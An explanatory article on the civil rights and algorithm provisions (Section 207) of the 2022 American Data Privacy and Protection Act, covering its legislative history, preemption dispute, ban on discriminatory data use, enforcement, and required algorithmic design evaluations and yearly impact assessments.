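# The Civil Rights and Algorithm Provisions of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act

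## What the bill was and why it reached algorithms

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA, H.R. 8152) was a bill in the United States Congress that would have set one national standard for how companies collect, use and share personal data. The country had no such general law in 2022. Most of the bill dealt with familiar privacy matters, such as limits on what companies may gather and people's right to see and delete their data. Section 207, "Civil rights and algorithms", would have gone further by banning discriminatory uses of personal data and requiring developers to evaluate certain algorithms before release. The largest companies would also have had to assess their algorithms every year and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House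 never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

### From draft to lapse

The bill grew out of a stalemate. In 2019 the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Roger Wicker, introduced competing privacy bills. *Lawmakers Unveil Landmark Bipartisan Privacy Proposal*, by the law firm Akin Gump, traces the negotiations back to those bills. On June 3, 2022, Wicker released a joint discussion draft with Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican. In House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *House and Senate Leaders Release Bipartisan Discussion Draft* (2022), the three called it the first comprehensive privacy proposal with support from both parties and both chambers, and listed protection against discriminatory use of data second among its aims.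 The draft soon became known as the "three corners" bill because three of the four senior members of the two committees supported it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Privacy Legislation Update* (2022). The fourth, Cantwell, by then chaired the Senate committee that would have to take the bill up.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the report that accompanies the bill, lists the steps that followed. A subcommittee heard eight witnesses on June 14, including David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Pallone, Rodgers, Jan Schakowsky and Gus Bilirakis formally introduced the bill on June 21, and the subcommittee approved an amended version by voice vote on June 23. On July 20 the full committee adopted another substitute text, amended it, and sent it to the House by a vote of 53 to 2. Because the bill was rewritten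 repeatedly, much of the commentary on it describes provisions that later drafts changed or dropped. The reported text is the July 20 version, printed in House Report 117-669.

With that vote a comprehensive privacy bill became available for a full chamber vote for the first time in either house, according to IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, from the association of privacy professionals. No floor vote came. The last version on record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), dates from December 30, 2022, when the committee filed its report. The Congress ended four days later and the bill died with it. (Its 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, lost the civil rights and algorithm provisions in redrafting, as The Record reported.)

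### The bargain over state law

Earlier federal privacy bills had stalled over whether federal law should displace state privacy laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue companies themselves (a private right of action). The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compares the ADPPA with competing proposals on both questions. A 2021 draft by the committee's Republicans preempted state law and allowed no private suits. Cantwell's Senate bill, the *Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act* (COPRA, 2021), allowed private suits and displaced only state laws that gave less protection. The ADPPA included both preemption and private suits, with limits on each. Individuals could sue only over certain sections and only after a delay, which the July amendments shortened from four years to two, according to WilmerHale's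 *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022).

In the reported text, no state could keep or adopt a law "covered by the provisions of this Act". Nineteen exceptions followed. They spared:

- civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws, and contract, tort and criminal law
- laws on data breach notices, facial recognition, medical records, and the privacy of employees and students
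- a few statutes by name, including Illinois's law on biometric data and California's right to sue over data breaches

The civil rights exception was unqualified. A state anti-discrimination statute that reached a company's algorithms would have survived preemption, but a state privacy statute that gave consumers rights against automated profiling probably would not have. The bill did not define "civil rights laws", so courts would have had to decide which statutes qualified.

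California stood to lose most if federal law preempted its own. Ashkan Soltani, who ran the state's privacy agency, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) that preemption would end Californians' right to opt out of programs that use artificial intelligence to profile them. Section 207 contained no equivalent opt-out. California's attorney general and nine colleagues from other states objected more generally that the bill set a "ceiling" for privacy rights instead of a "floor", and that states needed freedom to respond as technology changed.

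Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, offered the committee an amendment that would have let states go further than the federal standard, as IAPP's *A view from DC* describes. It failed by 8 votes to 48. Pallone opposed it because it would undo compromises already in the bill and risk losing Republican support. Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, then cast the only two votes against the bill, as Hendrix (2022) reported in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*. Fox Rothschild's *Congresswoman Says No to ADPPA Citing Preemption of California Law* (2022) notes that Eshoo also opposed the bill because she feared for the privacy of reproductive health data after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. As a concession to California, the reported text let the state's privacy agency enforce the federal law, though the Los Angeles Times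 thought it unclear whether Congress could give a state agency that power.

The 53 to 2 vote was not enough to overcome objections from the Speaker of the House and a Senate committee chair. In early September the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said that the bill should not override her state's law. About a week earlier, forty-eight public interest groups had written to her, calling the bill a "meaningful compromise" and warning that failure could stall progress for years. In the Senate, Cantwell, the committee chair, complained of "major enforcement holes". Whether California's law protected people better is less certain than its defenders implied. Mayer Brown's *The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a law firm's article from that October, mentions several experts who doubted it, including a former FTC chairman.

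### Whom and what the rules covered

Section 207 depends on five definitions. In the reported text, *covered data* is information that identifies a person or could reasonably be linked to a person or their device. The definition excludes de-identified data, employee data, publicly available information, and inferences drawn only from several public sources, provided the inferences reveal nothing sensitive.

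A *covered entity* is any business under the FTC's jurisdiction, telecommunications carrier or nonprofit that decides why and how to handle covered data. The definition excludes governments. A *service provider* handles covered data on behalf of a covered entity or a government, at its direction. An online lender that decides to score its applicants is a covered entity, and the software firm that runs the scoring on its instructions is a service provider. If the firm starts deciding for itself what to do with the applicants' data, it becomes a covered entity for that use.

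A *covered algorithm* must use machine learning, natural language processing, other artificial intelligence, or computation "of similar or greater complexity". It must also use covered data to make a decision or help a human make one. Ranking and recommending count, so the definition includes social media feeds as well as loan models. A system still qualifies if a human signs off on the result. A fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone with an income under $30,000, would probably not be complex enough to qualify. COPRA's definition was wider on this point, since it included processes derived from ordinary statistics.

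A *large data holder*, finally, is a covered entity or service provider that in the most recent calendar year

- had gross revenues of at least $250 million,
- handled covered data on more than 5 million people or devices, leaving aside data used only to complete a purchase, and
- handled sensitive data, such as health records, precise location or race, on more than 200,000 people or devices.

To count as a large data holder, a company had to meet all three conditions, and it did not qualify if it passed the thresholds only by counting email addresses, telephone numbers or log-in details. The Mayer Brown article gives a different test, from an earlier draft, under which data on 5 million people or sensitive data on 100,000 was enough. A retailer with revenues of $300 million, data on 6 million customers and sensitive data on 150,000 would be a large data holder under the earlier test but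 not under the reported one. Under the reported test, it would not have to assess its algorithms each year.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

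Suppose an online lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If the model lowers applicants' scores because they are Black, that is disparate treatment, and even a single rejected applicant has a complaint, whatever the overall approval rates. Now suppose the model uses no data on race but does use how long each applicant has lived at the same address, and Black applicants in the lender's area happen to have moved more recently. Nobody is treated differently because of race, but Black applicants are still approved at only two-thirds the rate of white applicants (40 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.67), and a disparate impact claim starts from this kind of gap. In hiring, guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact.

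A gap in the rates does not decide the case on its own. *Addressing the Intersection of Civil Rights and Privacy*, from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the sequence of proof in existing civil rights law. The plaintiff first shows the disparity. The company must then show that the practice was necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest, a defence known as business necessity. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that serves the same interest with a less discriminatory effect. In the example, the lender might prove that length of residence predicts repayment. The applicant might reply that a record of paying rent predicts it equally well and narrows the gap to 57% against 52%.

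Machine learning makes the second kind of case more likely. A model trained to predict repayment can end up using a proxy for race without anyone having designed it to, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

### The gap the committee saw

For decades, federal law had forbidden discrimination largely sector by sector, with separate statutes for housing, employment and credit. Public accommodations law governs much ordinary commerce, but in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 it covers physical places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Congress has not extended that law to online commerce, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether the corresponding disability rules apply there. An online shop that used customer data to hide its best offers from people of a particular religion might therefore break no federal civil rights statute, even though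 a hotel may not turn a guest away because of their religion.

Civil rights groups had pressed Congress on this point well before the ADPPA. In *Address Data-driven Discrimination, Protect Civil Rights*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, more than forty organisations told committee leaders, including Pallone, Wicker and Cantwell, that protections long established in brick-and-mortar commerce should apply to the internet economy. They also asked that companies anticipate the disparate impacts of their data use.

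The House Energy and Commerce Committee found the same gap in federal privacy law, which it concluded provided no "national baseline anti-discrimination protections" for the use of personal information. Federal privacy statutes are also sectoral, with separate laws for health providers and insurers, schools, lenders, and services aimed at children. They don't cover many companies and many kinds of data. In those cases the FTC has only a general power, and it must show either a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid or a promise that the company broke.

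The committee gave its reasoning on algorithms in one paragraph. It wrote that algorithms should be "tested and designed in ways that do not discriminate against individuals unintentionally". It added that some companies had begun to assess their own systems voluntarily, but that many large ones, including social media companies, kept deploying algorithms that might put people at serious risk. The word "unintentionally" places disparate impact at the centre of the concern. The evidence is thin. The committee cited a single news story from 2019 about what minority borrowers pay for home loans. The story supports the claim that data-driven decisions can disadvantage people of color, but it does little to show a gap in the law, because federal discrimination law already covers home lending. The committee's stronger argument is that testing was voluntary, so neither regulators nor the public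 could know which companies had done any.

### Earlier bills and the claim to be first

Little in Section 207 was new. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats first introduced in 2019, is mainly about automated decisions. The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) is to have the FTC require impact assessments of automated decision systems. Yvette Clarke reintroduced the act in the House in September 2025, according to the tracker congress.wiki (2025).

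COPRA is the closer predecessor, and the ADPPA copied its official statement of purpose word for word. Section 108 of COPRA, like Section 207 of the ADPPA, combined a ban on discriminatory data use with a yearly impact assessment of algorithms. COPRA protected more traits, including sexual orientation, gender identity and lawful source of income, but its ban applied only to housing, employment, credit, education and public accommodations. It required every covered company except small businesses to assess any algorithm it used in those fields. Companies would give the FTC their assessments on request, whereas the reported text of the ADPPA required companies to submit them.

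The Republican counterpart was Wicker's SAFE DATA Act. Pub K Group lists only Republican sponsors in 2020 and describes the bill as an update of Wicker's 2019 draft. It was a general privacy bill with a section called "Algorithm bias, detection, and mitigation," and it asked far less of companies than COPRA did. The FTC would pass on evidence of possible discrimination to the agencies that enforce civil rights law, and would study how algorithms might break that law. Section 207 of the ADPPA has a referral duty in nearly the same words. The ADPPA's drafters seem to have combined the two bills, taking the ban and the assessments from COPRA and the referrals from the SAFE DATA Act.

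Mayer Brown wrote in October 2022 that the ADPPA was the first federal bill on algorithmic decisions to have significant bipartisan support and momentum, and the first to combine rules on algorithmic accountability and bias with rules on privacy and security. This history supports the first claim. COPRA had only Democratic sponsors, and the SAFE DATA Act had only Republican ones. House committee staff released a bipartisan privacy draft after the rival bills of 2019, but no earlier comprehensive privacy bill had advanced as far as the ADPPA.

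Earlier bills had already combined data privacy with civil rights. COPRA did so in 2021, and the SAFE DATA Act did so in a weaker form in 2020. Outside Congress, *The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (2019), a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote with the advocacy group Free Press, aimed to prevent discrimination and give people control of their personal information. It also included audits for discriminatory processing. The ADPPA was the first such bill that many members of both parties were willing to vote for.

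## The ban on discriminatory uses of personal data

Section 207(a) contains a one-sentence prohibition and a short list of exceptions. The reported text protects six traits: race, color, religion, national origin, sex and disability. It forbids covered entities and service providers to collect, process or transfer covered data in a way that discriminates by any of these traits in people's equal enjoyment of "goods or services", or that "otherwise makes unavailable" that enjoyment. The rule applies whether or not an algorithm is involved, so a clerk who went through a customer list and turned away people with Arabic names could break it.

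### The wording

The ban would have applied to businesses of any size. The bill exempted small businesses from several other duties, such as letting customers export their data, but a shop with three employees and a mailing list would still have had to obey the ban.

The ban also binds service providers directly. If a lender hires a software firm to score applicants and the firm discriminates, the firm has violated Section 207(a). The lender is not liable for the firm's violation unless it actually knew, when it handed over the data, that the firm would break the law. It remains responsible for its own use of the scores. Under the bill as introduced, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) published in June, the lender would also have lost this protection if it merely had reason to know.

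The ban applies to collecting, processing and transferring data, which together cover nearly everything a company can do with it. Collecting means acquiring data in any way, processing includes storing and analysing it, and transferring includes licensing it or making it available. A data broker that sold shops a list of customers to avoid, sorted by religion, might therefore violate the ban even if the broker itself never refused anyone goods or services.

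Because "goods or services" is a wide category, the ban would have applied to a dating app, an online game or a clothes shop. COPRA's ban was confined to a few fields, such as housing and credit. However, "goods or services" does not include jobs.

The short list of protected traits omits age, marital status, military service and income. A streaming service could therefore charge people over 65 more without violating Section 207(a). The ban also omits union membership, which the bill treats as sensitive data elsewhere, and political party registration, which the yearly assessments had to consider.

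Sexual orientation and gender identity are also absent, although COPRA had named both. The word "sex" might cover them. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. The House Energy and Commerce Committee cited *Bostock* in a footnote on the gap in federal law, alongside *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 decision that struck down criminal bans on gay sex. The committee also described Section 207(a) as prohibiting discrimination "in line with current Supreme Court precedent". This is decent evidence of what the committee intended, but *Bostock* interpreted an employment statute, and a footnote in a committee report does not bind a court. A company could also point out that the drafters borrowed from COPRA but omitted these two traits.

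### The exceptions

A company may use covered data for "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination". An online lender must know or estimate its applicants' race to discover that its model approves Black applicants less often than white ones. Without the exception, cautious lawyers might have advised it never to hold such data. The exception covers only the testing, so a lender could not rely on it to reuse the data when deciding who receives its best offers. Mayer Brown noted that the bill left open how companies with no data on race should test. It was unclear, for instance, whether they would have to use a proxy method such as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address.

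Companies may also use covered data for "diversifying an applicant, participant, or customer pool". The word "pool" suggests recruitment more than selection. A private university could presumably use data on race to decide where to advertise its courses. It is less clear whether it could use the same data to decide whom to admit, because the bill defines neither "diversifying" nor "pool". Critics later called this exception a licence for quotas.

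The last exception covers private clubs and groups that are not open to the public. It refers to the equivalent exception in the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### Intent or effect

The bill does not define "discriminates", and the biggest uncertainty about the ban is whether it covers disparate impact or only disparate treatment. The best textual evidence that it covers disparate impact is the phrase "otherwise makes unavailable", which closely follows the wording of the Fair Housing Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the housing law covers disparate impact, partly because that phrase refers to the consequences of an action rather than intent.

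The best argument against reading Section 207(a) to cover "disparate impact" is that Section 207(c), on impact assessments, uses that term twice, while Section 207(a) never does. Courts often infer that a legislature that uses a term in one place and omits it in another did so intentionally.

The committee's reference to Supreme Court precedent leaves it unclear whether the ban covers unintentional discrimination, because the precedents differ from statute to statute. The Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the main housing and employment laws, but it has read the 1964 ban on discrimination in federally funded programmes as covering only intentional discrimination. The committee was concerned about algorithms that discriminate "unintentionally", but it raised this as a reason for testing them.

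Readers at the time disagreed about the ban. Access Now (2022), a digital rights group, said the June draft would "prohibit disparate impact in AI algorithms", though it was still reviewing the proposal. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought it unclear what legal standard would apply and what business justification would be enough. It also warned that it may be impossible to remove every disparate impact from some algorithms, even with objective and neutral criteria.

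Suppose a lender scores applicants by how long they have lived at one address, without intending to discriminate. If the ban covered only intentional discrimination, the lender would not have violated it, however wide the gap in approval rates between groups. If it also covered discriminatory effects, that gap could have supported a claim, and the lender would have needed a defence. Section 207(a) contained no business necessity defence. Courts would probably have borrowed one from existing civil rights law, but the text did not require them to. The bill required the FTC to publish guidance on Section 207 within two years of enactment, which might have helped companies but would not have bound the courts.

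### What civil rights groups expected

In *Statement of David Brody*, Brody (2022) made the civil rights case for the ban in the June draft, testifying for the Lawyers' Committee at the June 14 subcommittee hearing. He pointed to the gap in online commerce, where a business could legally charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians. He added that sector-specific laws may miss new kinds of intermediary. For example, a service that uses a discriminatory algorithm to find recruits for employers is not covered by federal employment law if it does not meet the definition of an "employment agency".

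The gap in existing law is narrower for race than parts of Brody's testimony suggest. He said that online businesses could deny service on the basis of race, but a civil rights statute from 1866, which he cited in a footnote, already bars intentional racial discrimination in contracts, including sales.

Brody cited Facebook, which had allowed discrimination by race, sex and age in the targeting and delivery of advertisements for housing, credit and jobs. Facebook changed its system under a legal settlement, but the federal housing department still charged it with race discrimination. Brody expected the ban to stop companies from targeting or delivering advertisements on the basis of protected traits. The reported text supports him on race and sex, but it would not have stopped advertisers from excluding older people. Brody also cited research suggesting that Facebook's delivery algorithms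 reproduced discrimination even when advertisers did not intend it. The ban would have prohibited this only if it covered discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination.

The same doubt applies to his example from retail. Some websites set prices partly by a shopper's distance from a physical store and from its competitors. Brody explained that low-income communities of color paid more than wealthier, whiter ones because many low-income neighbourhoods have few shops. Federal civil rights law covers this kind of commerce least, so the ban could have added the most protection here. But distance is a neutral factor, so a court that required discriminatory intent would have let the prices stand.

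Brody's costliest example came from lending. A Berkeley study found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest on home loans than white and Asian borrowers, which cost them $250 million to $500 million a year. Brody attributed such disparities to pricing algorithms. Federal law already forbids discrimination in home lending, so the ban would mainly have added another way to enforce these borrowers' rights.

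### Hiring tools and government agencies

Brody also described a hiring algorithm that Amazon used for years, which penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and gave lower priority to graduates of two all-women's colleges. Section 207(a) would not have applied to it, because the reported text excludes "employee data" from covered data. That term includes information that a prospective employer collects from job applicants during hiring, if the employer uses it solely for purposes related to their applications. The Senate Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Draft Legislation Section by Section Summary* shows that the June draft also excluded employee data, so the exclusion was already there when Brody testified.

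The ban therefore does not cover an employer's own screening tool, but it does cover a platform that decides which users see a job advertisement, because the platform is not acting as a prospective employer and uses data it gathered for other reasons. A firm that sells screening software is probably exempt too, as long as it handles applications only for the employer. If it kept the résumés to train a product for other customers, its use of them would no longer meet the "solely" requirement, and the data would probably become covered data.

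The exclusion left a smaller gap in protection than it might seem, because federal employment law already applies to employers who discriminate in hiring. The ban would have reached the intermediaries that may fall outside that law. The exclusion also means that the "applicant pool" in the diversity exception refers mostly to people applying for things other than a job with the company that holds their data, such as loans or university places.

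The ban also excludes government bodies, so a police force or a benefits office could not violate it. Brody expected the ban to apply to "commercial use of a biased facial recognition system". The word "commercial" was necessary because the ban would not cover police use, and the news story he cited concerned a man who went to jail after a flawed match. Government contractors are treated differently. The reported text excludes them from the definition of covered entity but includes them in the definition of service provider, and Section 207(a) binds covered entities and service providers alike. A company that ran a discriminatory system for a city might therefore have violated the ban, even though the city could not, if a court accepted that the city's programme was a "service".

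### Who could enforce the ban

The reported text treats a violation of the bill as a violation of an FTC rule, which would have allowed the FTC to seek civil penalties for a first offence. The agency usually cannot do this under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

Section 207(b) would have required the FTC to send any information it obtained that a company may have violated the ban, as far as federal law allowed, to any federal agency with authority to act on the violation. The FTC would also have reported to Congress each year on what it had sent. Referral would have worked best where civil rights law was already strong, as in housing, where another agency can bring a case. There may be no such agency for the online shop that refuses to sell to Christians, and the FTC would have had to act itself.

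State attorneys general and state privacy agencies could sue in federal court for an injunction, damages or civil penalties. They had to notify the FTC first and could not sue a company while the FTC was suing it over the same violation.

Individuals could sue too, but only under Section 403, which applies to certain parts of the bill. It includes Section 207(a) and excludes Sections 207(b) and 207(c), as Byte Back (2022), a privacy law blog, set out at the time. A person whom a company had refused because of their religion could go to court, but nobody could sue because a company had skipped its impact assessment. Mayer Brown wrote that private suits would not apply to Section 207's provisions on discrimination and left enforcement to the FTC and the states. That is wrong about the ban. The firm's article follows the introduced bill in several places, but the earlier version does not explain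 the mistake, because it also allowed private suits under Section 207(a). The two versions differed on other points:

| | Introduced bill | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| First private suits | 4 years after the law takes effect | 2 years after the law takes effect |
| Who could sue | An individual who suffers an injury | Any person or class of persons |
| Whom they could sue | Covered entities | Covered entities and service providers |
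| Demand letter without the required wording | The sender forfeits the right to sue | A court may dismiss the case until the sender complies |
| Section 207(a) | Included | Included |
| Sections 207(b) and 207(c) | Excluded | Excluded |

The law would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, and private suits could have begun two years after that. The bill required people to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general before suing, and gave both 60 days to decide whether to intervene. Anyone seeking an injunction also had to give the company 45 days' notice, and a court could dismiss that claim if the company fixed the problem in time. The bill exempted the smallest companies from private suits.

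Brody thought the right to sue in the June draft was so narrow that people would have a hard time enforcing their rights. He objected to the four-year wait and to the lack of punitive damages and of statutory damages, which are fixed sums a court can award without proof of loss. He also objected to the demand letter rule, under which ordinary consumers could lose their rights by omitting a sentence they had never heard of. The July amendments addressed some of these objections by halving the wait and limiting the demand letter rule to people with a lawyer.

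The July text did not add statutory damages, so a customer who paid $30 too much because of her sex could recover $30 and her legal costs. Byte Back pointed out that under COPRA she could have claimed $100 to $1,000 per violation per day. The July text also let companies use their terms of service to make most adults take their claims to private arbitration individually. According to Byte Back, the previous version had not let companies make people of any age give up group claims.

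Private plaintiffs would also have had to show a federal court that they had suffered a concrete injury. This would have been easy for someone who was refused a service or overcharged, but much harder for someone who was never shown an advertisement and might never learn that other people had seen it.

### Similar bans in state law

Maryland has enacted the closest equivalent to Section 207(a). Its Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 has much the same structure and the same exceptions, and it adds sexual orientation and gender identity to the list of traits. It also adds "unlawfully" before "discriminates", so a company could argue that the ban covers only conduct that some other law already prohibits. That reading would leave much of the gap in online commerce open. Many other states have followed Virginia's more modest 2021 model, which forbids companies to process personal data in violation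 of existing anti-discrimination laws.

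## The design evaluations and yearly impact assessments

People often cannot tell that an algorithm has turned them down or hidden an offer from them, so a ban that relies on complaints will miss many violations. Section 207(c) would have made companies look for problems themselves and report to the FTC.

### Evaluation before release

Under the reported text, any covered entity or service provider that "knowingly develops" a covered algorithm to handle covered data "in furtherance of a consequential decision" must conduct a design evaluation. Before deploying the algorithm, the developer must evaluate its design, structure and inputs, including any training data, to reduce the risk of certain harms. Small businesses are not exempt. The duty would have begun within two years of enactment, and it is unclear whether it would have covered algorithms already in use by then.

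A lender that bought a scoring model from a software firm would not have had to evaluate the model, because the firm had developed it. The lender could have asked to see the firm's evaluation, which Section 302 lists among the things a service provider may have to show its customers.

The bill does not specify how to carry out an evaluation, or whether a developer must repeat it after retraining a model on new data. While the bill awaited a floor vote, the advocacy newsletter The Nexus of Privacy published *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, which dismisses the requirements as too vague to have much effect. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2022), told the committee two days before its July vote that design evaluations were "inferior" to the yearly assessments, which cover algorithms already in use.

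### The yearly assessment

A large data holder must assess any covered algorithm that handles covered data and that it uses "in a manner that poses a consequential risk of harm" to a person or group. The first assessment is due within two years of enactment. Each one must contain:

- a detailed description of the algorithm's design process and methods
- a statement of its purpose and proposed uses
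- a detailed description of its data, including the categories of input and any training data
- a description of its outputs
- an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- a detailed description of the steps the company has taken or will take to mitigate potential harms

The last item names five kinds of harm, which the design evaluations must also address. The word "including" leaves room for others.

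- harm to people under 17
- harm from advertising housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance or credit, or from deciding who gets access to them
- harm from deciding who gets access to places of public accommodation, particularly where it relates to protected traits
- disparate impact by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability
- disparate impact by political party registration

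Party registration was a late addition. When the subcommittee debated the bill, members had pressed for assessments to consider political viewpoint, according to National Law Review. Registration is much narrower than viewpoint. If a social media feed demoted posts against abortion, the party registration provision would cover the effect only if it differed between groups such as registered Republicans and Democrats. Because the bill's ban on discrimination omits party registration, a company could have reported such a disparity and lawfully left it in place.

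No item on the list requires a company to measure outcomes for different groups. The Nexus of Privacy's *Automated Systems and Discrimination*, comments for an FTC forum, makes this objection, and the wording supports it. A company could hardly explain how it was mitigating a disparate impact without some idea of whether there was one, but a lender could write that it had removed ZIP codes from its model without reporting its approval rates for Black and white applicants.

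The reference to employment also covers less than it seems to, because the bill's exclusion of employee data would usually exempt an employer's own résumé screener from both duties. The ACLU warned that firms selling hiring software might also be exempt.

The bill defines neither "consequential risk of harm" nor "consequential decision". The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA Advances. But what about the elephant?* reported that July that two think tank analysts, Brandon Pugh and Sofia Lesnes, found the meaning of "consequential risk" unclear. Decisions about housing and credit presumably count, since the list of harms mentions them. It is less clear whether an algorithm that picks a 15-year-old's next video counts. The company would have made the first judgment, and it would have filed no assessment if it thought the risk too small. FTC guidance might have helped, but the guidance and the first assessments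 had the same two-year deadline, so companies might have had to finish their assessments before they saw the guidance.

### An example

A hypothetical rental-listing platform has $400 million in revenue, data on 20 million people, and sensitive data, such as income and race, on 1 million of them. Assuming the exclusions for payment and log-in data make no difference, it would be a large data holder under the ADPPA. It uses one machine learning model to choose which listings each visitor sees first, and it is building another to score applicants for landlords. In this example, the ADPPA became law on January 1, 2023.

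Because the ranking model affects people's access to housing, the platform would have had to finish an impact assessment of it by January 1, 2025, and send the assessment to the FTC within 30 days, by January 31 at the latest. The next assessment would have been due a year later. If the platform planned to release the scoring model in March 2025, it would have had to evaluate the model before releasing it, file the evaluation within 30 days of finishing it, and include the model in its yearly assessments after that.

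The platform would have had to explain, for instance, why it needed visitors' browsing history for the ranking model when it already knew their budget and how many bedrooms they wanted. To address mitigation, it might have described a test of whether Black and white visitors with the same budget saw listings in different neighbourhoods.

With revenue of $100 million, the platform would not be a large data holder, however many people it had data on, so it would not have to do a yearly assessment. It would still have to evaluate the scoring model before release. If it bought the model instead of building it, the vendor would have to do the evaluation, and the platform would have no duties under Section 207(c). The platform would still have to obey the ban on discrimination and, under Section 301, write a general privacy assessment every two years. The bill required it to keep that assessment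 but not to send it to the FTC.

### After filing

Companies must give their evaluations and assessments to the FTC, and to Congress on request. Publishing a summary is optional. The ACLU wanted the committee to require detailed summaries, because the public would otherwise learn very little. Companies may withhold trade secrets and other confidential or proprietary information from the public.

The FTC may use information it obtains solely from these filings only to enforce the ADPPA and consent orders and to carry out its study for Congress. It could not, for example, use that information to build a competition case. This limit is hard to reconcile with the FTC's duty to refer possible discrimination to other agencies. If the rental platform's filing suggested that it steered Black visitors away from certain areas, the FTC would most naturally refer the matter to the housing department.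 But the department would be enforcing the Fair Housing Act, and it is unclear whether the FTC could share the information for that purpose.

Section 207(c) lets the FTC make binding rules only on how large data holders submit assessments and how they may exclude low-risk algorithms. It does not mention rules on how to test for disparate impact or who is qualified to do it. The bill also requires the FTC to study the filings and, within three years of enactment, report to Congress on best practices and ways to reduce harm, with recommendations for legislation.

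Section 207(c) would not have barred a company from deploying an algorithm that did poorly in its assessment. The company would not have needed the FTC's approval in advance, or had to show that its mitigation worked. If an assessment revealed discrimination, the FTC could have used it as evidence that the company had violated the ban. The FTC could also have sought penalties from a company that filed nothing, but individuals could not have sued over that.

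### What changed before the committee vote

Both duties were broader in the bill Pallone introduced in June 2022. *US Congress tries to decode algorithms* (2022), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes that version, as does much of Mayer Brown's article.

| | Introduced bill | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| External, independent auditor or researcher | Yes, "to the extent possible" | No requirement |
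| Algorithms that need a yearly assessment | Those that "may cause potential harm" | Those that pose "a consequential risk of harm" |
| Comparison with non-automated decisions | Reasons why the algorithm is superior | No requirement |
| Foreseeable capabilities beyond the proposed use | Included | No requirement |
| Algorithms that need a design evaluation | Those that handle covered data or publicly available information | Those that handle covered data for a "consequential decision" |
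| Party registration | Not listed | Listed as a harm |

The requirement to assess necessity and proportionality may preserve some of the lost comparison with non-automated decisions. The rental platform might still have to explain why landlords need a score at all, but it would not have to argue that the score is better than a letting agent's judgment.

The removal of the auditor drew the most criticism. *Changes Made in the AINS* (2022), a list of the "most significant changes" in the July 19 substitute text, mentions the new risk threshold but not the auditor.

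### The dispute over independent audits

Civil rights groups supported the assessments but wanted someone outside the company to carry them out. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2022) praised the bill for raising the bar on civil rights and asked for an independent auditor. The letter also described the design evaluations as requiring companies to have algorithms "audited for bias", which overstates the requirement because developers would have checked their own work.

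The Nexus of Privacy based its argument on Facebook's record. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race, and Facebook promised to fix the problem. ProPublica tested again in 2017 and found that Facebook had not fixed it. This is good evidence that outsiders find problems companies miss or leave unfixed. It is weaker evidence for the clause the committee removed, because ProPublica chose its own target and Facebook was not paying for the test. A company could also have avoided the clause by saying that an external audit was not possible.

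The best argument for self-assessment is that only a system's creators have the information and expertise that an assessment needs, as Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Any such law therefore leaves firms some discretion and depends on their cooperation. Selbst, a law professor, expects the profit motive and the fear of liability to hinder the first aim of these laws, which is to make firms deal with harms early. He is more hopeful about the second aim, building up records that policymakers can learn from, because it can succeed even if firms comply imperfectly.

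Section 207(c) seems better suited to the second aim. The FTC would have collected filings from many large companies and studied them for Congress. But if a company recorded a disparity in its approval rates, it might also have given the FTC evidence for a case under the ban, so its lawyers would have had reason to keep the assessment vague. An outside auditor might have resisted that pressure, though perhaps not strongly if the company chose and paid the auditor.

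Industry's main objection was cost. Mayer Brown expected the level of detail to require "significant resources" during development, and more for monitoring afterwards. The Nexus of Privacy had heard only that audits would burden small companies, and called this "clearly nonsense" because the yearly assessments applied only above $250 million in revenue. That answers the objection for the assessments. However, the introduced bill also called for auditors in design evaluations, which small developers had to carry out too, so the objection had some force there. (A 2024 draft of the successor bill brought back "certified independent auditors", according to R Street Institute's *House Energy and Commerce panel advances draft privacy bill*.)

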